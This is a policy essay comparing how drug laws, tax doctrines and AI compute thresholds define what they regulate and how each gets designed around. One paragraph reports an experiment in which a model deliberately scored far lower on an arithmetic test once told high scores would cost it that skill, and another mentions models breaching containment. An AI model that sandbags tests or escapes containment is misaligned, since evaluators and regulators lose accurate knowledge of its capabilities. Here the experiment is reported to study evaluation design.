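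| Analogue law | US Analogue Act of 1986 | It is similar to a listed drug in structure, and in actual or claimed effect |
| Ban by effect | UK Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 | It can affect the mind, and no exemption applies |

A named list is the easiest kind of rule to apply in court, because once a laboratory has identified the substance, nobody has to show what it does. But officials usually have to gather evidence of harm before they add a name, and sellers can use that time to find a replacement. The *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), by Britain's Home Office, describes a game of "cat and mouse" in which slightly different drugs appeared after the government controlled earlier ones. British ministers can control a drug for 12 months while experts assess it, which shortens the delay, but somebody still has to notice each new drug first.

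### Whole families of chemicals

A generic class defines a family of chemicals by the structure its members share. It can include substances that nobody has made yet, so a substance that a seller has changed slightly may still fall within the definition.

The largest recent example concerns fentanyl, an opioid prescribed for pain that has caused a great many overdose deaths. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used an emergency power to put a family of fentanyl-related substances into Schedule I, the most restricted category in American drug law. Congress extended the order several times, then made it permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*, or HALT Fentanyl Act.

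The family has thousands of members. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that the effects of many of them are unknown, which seems to be why the DEA could not make the controls permanent through its own procedures. Some critics say the definition is both over-inclusive, because it may cover substances with no effect, and under-inclusive, because dangerous opioids can lie outside the family.

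Over-inclusion is more serious here than in DNA screening, where a false alarm leads to a few questions. Some offences involving these substances carry mandatory minimum prison sentences, so a court might have to impose one for a substance that turns out to be harmless. Other bills in Congress would have created a quick way to remove a harmless substance from the list of controlled substances, and one would have let courts resentence people convicted over it. The HALT Fentanyl Act has neither provision, so the DEA can remove a substance only through its ordinary process.

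Scientists have to study the family to find out which members are harmless, and Schedule I status makes that harder. Congress tried to reduce the burden. A researcher who already has a DEA registration for Schedule I or II drugs, and whose project has certain federal funding or approval, can start within 30 days of notifying the agency. A researcher without a registration should get an answer within 45 days. People already studying a substance when it enters Schedule I can continue while they apply. These changes help, but a chemist who wants to test a few hundred possible painkillers still has more paperwork for those in the family than for unlisted ones outside it.

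In December 2016 Britain controlled a broad class of synthetic cannabinoids, which have effects like those of cannabis, and had to exclude several compounds with medical uses. It narrowed the definition in 2019 because the original also covered unrelated compounds that researchers needed.

American crime laboratories reported far fewer members of the fentanyl family after the 2018 order. But China, then a major source, controlled the whole family in May 2019, so the American order may not be the only cause of the decline. Overdose deaths are a poor measure of the order's effect because the order does not cover fentanyl itself, which the law already controlled separately.

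A 2019 bill in Congress would have added to Schedule I a class of opioids defined by how they act on the body, whatever their structure. This would have covered the dangerous opioids that the fentanyl definition leaves out. But the class includes morphine, an ordinary hospital medicine, so such a rule needs careful exceptions.

### Similarity to a listed drug

The US Analogue Act allows prosecutors to treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it is intended for human consumption and its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug. Federal courts have generally also required a substantially similar effect on the nervous system, or evidence that the defendant claimed or intended such an effect. The Act resembles patent law's doctrine of equivalents, but vagueness matters more here because the penalty is prison.

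Chemists have no agreed scale for how similar two structures are. In a 1992 case in Colorado, experts disagreed over whether a substance was similar enough to a listed drug, and some of the government's own experts thought it wasn't. The judge ruled that the law was too vague to apply to that substance. If specialists couldn't agree after studying the question, a seller could hardly have known the answer beforehand.

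Other courts have usually upheld the law, but experts may dispute the same substance again in each prosecution, because one jury's finding that it is an analogue doesn't bind the next. Two people who sell the same powder in different cities could therefore get different verdicts. Once the substance is on a list, juries no longer have to decide whether it is an analogue, so verdicts can't differ for that reason.

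Prosecutors also have to prove what the seller knew. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the defendant had sold powders labelled "not for human consumption". The trial judge had told jurors, in effect, that they didn't need to decide whether the defendant knew the powders were illegal or knew what made them so. The Supreme Court held that the government must prove that the defendant knew some drug law controlled the substance, or knew the features that made it an analogue. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether the judge's error had affected the verdict.

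The knowledge requirement makes the vagueness less unfair, because somebody who doesn't know what is in a packet shouldn't be convicted. It also makes cases harder to prove. The Congressional Research Service reports that the DEA considers analogue control less effective in practice than listing a substance. The agency has an interest in rules that are easier to enforce, but the court cases support its view.

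Because the law counts a substance as an analogue only if its structure is similar to that of a controlled drug, an optimizer could get around it by finding a substance with the same effect and an unrelated structure, however dangerous that substance is. Dropping the similarity requirement would close this gap, but it would also remove the part of the definition that a seller can check without testing the substance on anybody.

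### Banning an effect

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines drugs by their effect instead of their chemical structure. It applies to any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act bans making, supplying, importing and exporting such substances for people to consume, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Simple possession is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

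On its own, that definition would cover alcohol and caffeine, so the Act exempts them, along with nicotine, tobacco, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the 1971 law. It also exempts activities such as health care and research. A Home Office review found no evidence by 2018 that the Act had harmed these activities or the trade in exempt substances. That compares well with the fentanyl rules, although the review had much more data about shops and drug users than about laboratories.

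A definition like this should be almost impossible to design around with a new molecule, because it is based on the drug's effect on the mind, which is what customers pay for.

Defendants attacked the definition and its exemptions in court instead. Several who were selling nitrous oxide (laughing gas), which is also an anaesthetic, argued that it was exempt as a medicine. Some early prosecutions failed, and Hansard's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 Debate* (2017) records a member of the House of Lords asking whether the government would review the Act as a result. The minister replied that two recent outcomes were not legally binding. The Court of Appeal later ruled that canisters made and sold purely for recreation were not medicines. In another case it ruled that the gas is psychoactive under the Act.

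Other defendants argued that the government's laboratory tests could not show what a synthetic cannabinoid would do to a person. The argument had some merit, because the Act defines the substances it covers by their effect on a person who consumes them, and the tests were done in vitro. Crown Court judges nevertheless found that the Act covered the substances in those cases.

To avoid repeating this argument in every trial, officials prepare evidence on one substance at a time, so in practice a ban by effect relies on a growing list of tested substances. A forensic laboratory first matches the seized sample to a known reference substance. If government scientists have already tested that substance, they supply a statement about its effects. If not, the police must commission tests and then decide whether a prosecution is worthwhile. Scotland's rules on corroboration required further evidence,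 so prosecutions there didn't begin until May 2017, a year after the Act took effect.

### What happened after the British ban

The Act's clearest success was in shops. Within six months, police had identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs and 31 specialist shops that had closed. Much of this happened before the police had to use their new powers. One officer recalled that 14 of the 24 shops in his area had shut before anyone could deliver a warning letter. A shopkeeper with fixed, visible premises has good reason to obey a clear ban, even if lawyers can still argue about exactly what it covers.

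Some of the change began before the Act, however. Police and local officials in Scotland and Northern Ireland had nearly ended the retail trade by using other laws. In a survey covering England and Wales, the share of recent users who had last bought from a shop fell from 34% in 2014/15 to 25% in 2015/16, though that drop could have been chance. It fell to 13% in the first survey year after the Act, a statistically significant drop. A change in the question's wording makes the comparison less exact.

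Many of the sales moved to street dealers. One Scottish charity reported that synthetic cannabinoids had risen from £7 to £12 a gram over three years, and stimulants from £10 to £30. Part of that period came before the Act, so the ban may not explain the whole increase. But interviews with users and drug workers also suggest that the ban raised prices and made the drugs harder to find.

Courts in England, Wales and Scotland had recorded 272 prosecutions and 183 convictions by the end of the period the review covered. In 2017 there were 215 prosecutions in England and Wales, compared with about 42,000 under the 1971 law. That difference is weak evidence of how hard the Act is to enforce, because the 1971 law covers drugs that are much more widely used and makes simple possession a crime. The Home Office said it couldn't tell whether convictions were unusually easy or difficult to get.

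New drugs continued to appear in Britain, judging from a small number of forensic samples. The review offers two explanations. Selling drugs outside the 1971 law's lists was now illegal, but the penalties were lighter than under that law, so sellers still had a reason to choose them. Makers also supply a worldwide market and design drugs to get around other countries' lists. A country can therefore close the gap in its own law without removing the incentive to design new drugs.

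Even if the number of new drugs in Britain had halved between 2015 and 2017, the Act might not have been the cause. The number of new substances first reported in Europe each year fell from 98 in 2015 to 51 in 2017, although most European countries had not passed a ban like Britain's. China, where many of the substances came from, had controlled 116 of them in October 2015.

Evidence about drug use is somewhat better. Use of the newly banned drugs fell considerably among adults, mainly among those aged 16 to 24. The Home Office thinks the Act was probably the main cause, because overall drug use didn't fall and people didn't seem less willing to admit taking these drugs. Nitrous oxide use apparently didn't change. In prisons, use stayed high or rose. Deaths linked to the drugs fell in England and Wales but increased significantly in Scotland, under the same definition. The ban applied to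 the whole country at once, so researchers had no unaffected region for comparison.

The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, a drug-policy campaign group, called the same findings an admission of "extensive failure" in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018). They disagree mostly about which aims matter. The Act ended open sales and probably reduced casual use. It didn't stop suppliers from responding to bans with new drugs, which was also one of its stated aims, and it did little for prisoners and homeless people, who were among those most at risk. *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Humphries, 2022) reviewed later data from several public sources and also found a gap between politically convenient legislation and reducing harm.

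British ministers kept adding drugs to the named lists after the Act took effect. They added 29 substances in June 2017 and another that November, because listing brings higher penalties and makes possession a crime. In November 2023 they added nitrous oxide, five years after the Court of Appeal confirmed that the Act's effect-based ban already covered it.

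## Combining structural and functional tests, and keeping them current

British drug law now combines a ban based on effect with a list of named substances that ministers keep extending. Lawmakers in other fields have combined the two approaches in similar ways. Such combinations are hard to make work for AI models, because laws on these models start from a numerical threshold and the technology changes within months.

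### When a precise rule is worth drafting

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between rules and standards as a choice about when to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers who write a rule do that work before anyone acts. Under a standard such as "drive safely", courts do much of it afterwards, and people must guess what the courts will decide. A rule therefore takes more work to draft but less each time someone applies it.

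Suppose a town wants quieter gardens. It could ban leaf blowers louder than 65 decibels at 15 metres, or it could ban "unreasonably loud" ones. Setting the decibel limit costs £500,000 in measurement and consultation, but an official with a sound meter can then settle each dispute for £100. The vaguer wording costs £50,000 to draft, but each dispute costs £1,000 in witnesses' and lawyers' time. The decibel limit costs £450,000 more at the start and saves £900 per dispute, so it becomes cheaper after 500 disputes, which takes less than two years if there are 300 a year.

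Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A rule can have forty conditions, while a judge applying a standard may consider only one factor. People who complain that rules are over-inclusive are often comparing a crude rule with a carefully applied standard, when lawmakers could have written a more detailed rule.

The arithmetic assumes that a rule stays useful once it is drafted. Over ten years and 3,000 disputes, the decibel limit would cost £800,000 and the standard £3.05 million. Suppose manufacturers keep finding machines that stay under 65 decibels but are just as annoying, perhaps because they whine at a higher pitch, and each redraft costs £200,000. With the twelfth redraft, the limit would cost more than the standard. Engineers working by hand might have found two or three such machines in a decade, but a program connected to a good acoustic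 simulator could plausibly find a dozen.

The tax scholar David Weisbach argued in 1999 for adding a general standard to the tax rules. A tax code made only of rules has to treat even the rarest transactions correctly, because taxpayers will start using any that it treats too generously. Ten companies a year may use such a transaction for ordinary reasons, and then ten thousand may use it to save tax. If judges can disallow abusive transactions under a general standard, drafters can write simple rules for common transactions and ignore most of the rare ones.

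Weisbach's argument fits well with Kaplow's, since the rules handle common cases and the standard, which takes more work to apply, handles rare ones. Automated search turns up more of the rare cases, which makes the standard more valuable but also gives judges more cases to hear.

### Evidence on rules written around results

Under *performance-based regulation*, the government sets a result and lets companies decide how to achieve it. American presidents of both parties have favoured this approach. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns against treating the approach as a cure-all and urges regulators to study how each alternative will be enforced.

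The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* points out that inspectors need a way to measure performance, which can be hard when a problem is spread over many places or needs continuous monitoring. New Zealand had this problem with its building code of the early 1990s, which required walls to keep water out but let builders choose how. Inspectors couldn't tell from a new wall whether it would leak five years later, and around 42,000 homes were affected, according to a 2009 estimate.

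Performance rules therefore work best when someone independent can measure the result soon and cheaply in the conditions that matter, as is easy with a noise limit. A rule against catastrophes caused by AI doesn't meet these requirements, because waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would defeat the rule's purpose.

Regulators who can't measure results can regulate how companies plan. *Management-Based Regulation* sets out when this is likely to work better than prescribing either technology or performance. California took this route in 2025 with SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. But legislators still had to decide which developers to cover, and they used a structural definition to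 do it.

### A presumption based on training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses it to identify models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced systems. Developers of these models have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

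The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do. Such challenges are meant to be rare. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer has to argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk.

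Engineers estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens of training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 competed with leading models when it came out in December 2024.

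DeepSeek had no need of a design-around to get under the line. It had good reasons to economise on chips whatever European law said.

As with the foundry presumption for chips, the company has the burden of proof. But rebuttal can only correct over-inclusion, because no presumption applies to models below the threshold. The outcome also depends on how officials treat the evidence. If they accept weak arguments, the threshold means little, and if they reject every argument, the presumption is an ordinary threshold.

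### California and New York

SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Legislators raised this figure from $100 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

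The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, used a spending test instead of a revenue test. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as some much cheaper models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Before the Act took effect, New York amended it to follow California's law more closely, with the same 10²⁶ figure and a $500 million revenue test. The amended Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

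Neither state copied the EU's presumption, so a developer over the threshold can't avoid its duties by showing that its model is harmless. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both states put duties only on developers. A company that builds a powerful system around somebody else's model may therefore have no duties under either law.

The revenue test spares start-ups from the most expensive requirements, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of what its model can do. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes the legislature's finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

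### Why training compute became a weaker proxy

Training compute was a fairly good guide to capability while developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Developers now also use better algorithms, which get more out of each operation, and distillation, which transfers some of a large model's ability to a small one. A finished model can also reason for longer before it answers, use search engines and other software, or work with copies of itself. A count of training operations does not capture most of these gains.

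The EU's drafters expected some of these problems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and counts operations used to generate artificial training data as well as those used in training. It also says the compute threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

It is harder to say whether the threshold should rise or fall. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, close to some published estimates for language models. After three years, a capability that once required 10²⁵ operations would require about 3.7 × 10²³. To keep covering models with that capability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about a twenty-seventh of its original level.

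Political pressure is to raise the threshold instead, because developers' budgets have grown and more models now exceed 10²⁵. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher number to lighten the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported combining a revision with a way to rebut the classification. A higher threshold would reduce over-inclusion among large models but worsen under-inclusion among small, efficient ones.

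The disagreement is partly about which of two aims the threshold should serve, since a single number can't serve both. If the aim is to watch whichever models are most advanced, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances, and both the EU and California describe their target roughly in those terms. If the aim is to prevent a particular harm, such as help with a serious cyberattack, the threshold should fall as that ability becomes cheaper to develop. A model that was dangerous in 2024 doesn't become safe because better ones exist in 2026, though defences may have improved by then.

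As of September 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. EU lawmakers amended other parts of the AI Act in May, and enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August.

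### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of the compute threshold need it only to show officials where to look first, not to identify dangerous models accurately. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, and outsiders can check the estimate to some extent against cloud bills and chip purchases. Most academics and small companies fall far below the threshold and can ignore it.

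Suppose 100 new models appear in a year, ten of them are dangerous, and a full evaluation costs €500,000. Evaluating all of them would cost €50 million. If 20 exceed the compute threshold and eight of those are dangerous, evaluating only the 20 costs €10 million and misses two dangerous models. Officials could then give the other 80 a quick check at €20,000 each. That adds €1.6 million, not counting any follow-up, and might find one of the two.

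The case for this filter weakens as more of the dangerous models fall below the threshold. If only four of the ten exceeded it, the filter would miss six for the same €10 million.

California's process for reviewing the definitions in SB 53 favors structural ones. When the Department of Technology recommends changes, it must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three criteria, while a capability test does well on almost none. The department must also consider technological developments, which might favor a capability test.

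### A catch-all clause for models below the line

The AI Act has a *catch-all clause* for models that its threshold misses. Such a clause extends a rule based on a list or a number to other cases according to their use, user or effect. The Commission can designate a model of any size if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the threshold is meant to catch. Officials can consider how many people use the model, how independently it acts and which tools it can access. The general purpose criterion plays a similar role for unlisted chemicals.

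A catch-all covers only the cases that somebody notices, and noticing them takes staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. In *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, Bertuzzi (2026) describes an internal document that listed work on the designation criteria among the tasks to postpone.

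Designation also gives developers less notice than a numerical threshold does, because they can check their own training compute but can't be sure how the Commission will judge "equivalent" capabilities. The Act partly addresses this by letting a developer ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. If officials almost never designate anything, developers will reasonably base their plans on the threshold alone.

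### The difficulty of testing capabilities

To designate a small model with confidence, officials need to know what it can do. A test can understate a model's ability, just as the car reached only 190 kilometres per hour because its driver was timid. *Elicitation* means trying different instructions, tools and amounts of reasoning time to bring out a model's full ability. A tester who does this badly will report that a capable model is harmless.

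Even careful testers may miss a dangerous ability because they make too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 tries. A tester who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of seeing no success (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). Someone who makes 1,000 attempts after release has a 99% chance of at least one success. More attempts would help the tester, but some tasks take hours of computing and need an expert to judge each answer.

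A model may also behave differently when it appears to be under test. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with documents indicating that its arithmetic skills would be removed if it scored well. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. As with the Volkswagen software, a correctly run test produced a misleading result, but here nobody had to program the behavior. The researchers set up the incentive deliberately, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

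Evaluators can respond by making tests look like ordinary use, examining a model's internal workings and comparing its results across many settings. To do this, they need good access to the model. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes draft rules on when the Commission can obtain a model's weights, its source code and the computers needed to run it.

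Capability tests also have to wait until a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate training compute during planning. *Recital 111* acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities only after release. Developers can design around a fixed test, too. If the law applied to every model that scored above 60% on a published set of questions, a developer could train a model to score 59% without making it less capable elsewhere. The test score would still be a proxy, although probably a closer one than training compute.

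### The economic substance doctrine

In 2010 Congress wrote into the tax code the *economic substance* doctrine, which American courts had long applied to tax schemes. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

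Suppose a company pays $100,000 in fees for a series of trades. It expects to earn $150,000 from them before fees and to receive deductions that save it $2 million in tax. The expected profit is $50,000, or 2.5% of the tax saving. Under the tax code, a possible profit counts only if it is substantial in relation to the tax benefit, so the company would probably lose the deductions.

Congress set no percentage. If it had chosen 10%, a program would soon have found trades with an expected profit of $201,000. The threshold would still have helped somewhat, because real profits are harder to arrange than paperwork.

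The doctrine can also apply to a tax shelter that software produced without anyone intending it, because a transaction must pass both tests and the first doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

Congress left unclear when the doctrine is relevant, and the tax authority declined to publish a general list of transactions that are safe from it. Judges have applied such doctrines inconsistently. In *The substantive canons of tax law*, Choi attributes this to the traditional tests, which weigh the facts of a case but ignore the statute at issue. Choi proposes that judges treat the doctrines as presumptions about a statute's meaning, which its text or purpose could rebut. That would help a taxpayer who uses a tax credit as Congress intended, even though the investment makes no sense without the credit.

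The critics may exaggerate the confusion. *Corporate Shams* argues that more than a century of court opinions shows where legal planning becomes abuse. A company with good lawyers can probably tell which side of that line most transactions fall on. But each case takes years, and the threat of losing in court is a weak deterrent if nobody audits the scheme.

This device works poorly for compute thresholds. A law could forbid developers from reducing training compute mainly to avoid regulation, but using less compute also saves money and looks like good engineering, so nearly every developer would have a genuine commercial reason to do so. Tax shelters are easier to identify because they usually look pointless apart from the tax they save. Narrow provisions, such as California's requirement to count compute from later training stages, work better here.

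### Attacking a rule before and after it takes effect

Drafters can look for gaps before a rule takes effect, as researchers have proposed for tax law. For an AI threshold, they could start with a list of existing models, ask experts which ones the law ought to cover, and count how many the draft misclassifies. This only tests the rule against models that weren't designed to avoid it, so a second team, with software and an incentive to succeed, would then have to look for arrangements that defeat the draft.

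Public consultation is a weak substitute. California's Department of Technology invited comments on SB 53's definitions until June 2026, but a company that had found a profitable gap had every reason not to report it. Governments could pay for reports of gaps, as software companies do for security flaws, but the reward would have to compete with the value of using the gap.

Testing after a rule takes effect can reveal what its drafters didn't imagine. NIST plans to test DNA screeners this way. The EU has a panel of independent scientists, appointed in June 2026, who can alert the Commission to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed to questions put to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, including every case in which a model had breached containment.

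California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If legislators adopted them, the compute threshold would matter less. Someone would still have to decide how much testing a small company needs, and that may require another kind of threshold.

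Testing is useful only if somebody can act on the results. The Commission can designate a model that its threshold missed, but California's officials can only recommend a new definition for legislators to pass.

### How long a gap stays open

Suppose every revision of a rule closes all the known gaps, and somebody finds a new one *a* months later. If the rule is revised every *T* months, and *a* is smaller than *T*, a gap is open for a fraction 1 − *a*/*T* of the time. If the new gap is found after four months and the rule is revised every three years, a gap is open 89% of the time (1 − 4/36).

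| New alternative found after | Revised every 3 years | Revised every year | Revised every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 89% | 67% | 33% |
| 1 month | 97% | 92% | 83% |

If better search cuts the time needed to find an alternative from 24 months to four, a rule that worked for two-thirds of each three-year revision cycle will work for a ninth of it. Revising the rule yearly recovers only part of the loss. This calculation applies if a company can sell an alternative as soon as it finds one, which is roughly true of a tax scheme but not of a chip.

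Officials could also revise the rule whenever an alternative appears, rather than on fixed dates. If the next alternative appears *a* months after each revision and officials take *r* months to respond, the gap is open for *r*/(*a* + *r*) of the time. When *a* is four months, a two-month response leaves it open 33% of the time and a one-year response 75%. The two-month response leaves the gap open for the same share of the time as a revision every six months, but if the next alternative takes two years to appear, officials can leave the rule alone for those two years.

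Few legal systems move that fast. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by itself, but the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. In California, an early draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust who the law covers. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report of recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027. Even if they passed a bill that year in response, it would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did.

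### Constant revision and secret thresholds

Frequent rule changes also have drawbacks. A developer may plan a training run many months ahead and needs to know which duties will apply when it ends. Large companies can afford lawyers to follow every amendment, while small ones may avoid the regulated activity. Each revision gives lobbyists another chance to change what the rule covers, and it gives the next automated search a new definition to design around. Regular updates may also achieve little, as in He's simulation.

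Officials may also revise a threshold too soon. GovAI describes a dilemma in AI policy, where acting early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. If officials changed the threshold after every impressive new model, it would reflect publicity as much as danger. It seems better to change it seldom, on a known timetable, and use a catch-all clause for urgent exceptions, though this works only if officials are willing to use the clause.

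Keeping the threshold secret doesn't stop people from designing to it, because each decision officials make reveals something about where it lies. Suppose the leaf-blower limit is a secret number between 50 and 100 decibels and the town answers each application with yes or no. Honest gardeners, who apply once, don't learn the limit. But a manufacturer can submit a machine at 75 decibels, then one halfway through whichever range remains, and so on. After six answers it knows the limit to within one decibel.

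A secret limit also denies people fair notice. Courts can't easily check whether officials apply it equally, and former officials can sell what they remember. If a regulator of AI models kept its limit secret, developers might also cancel harmless projects for fear of crossing it.

Keeping detection methods secret is easier to defend than keeping legal duties secret. The US tax authority publishes the tax code but not the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. An AI evaluator can likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a law and keep the test questions secret, because a developer doesn't need to see the questions to know that the law covers a model able to carry out a serious cyberattack.
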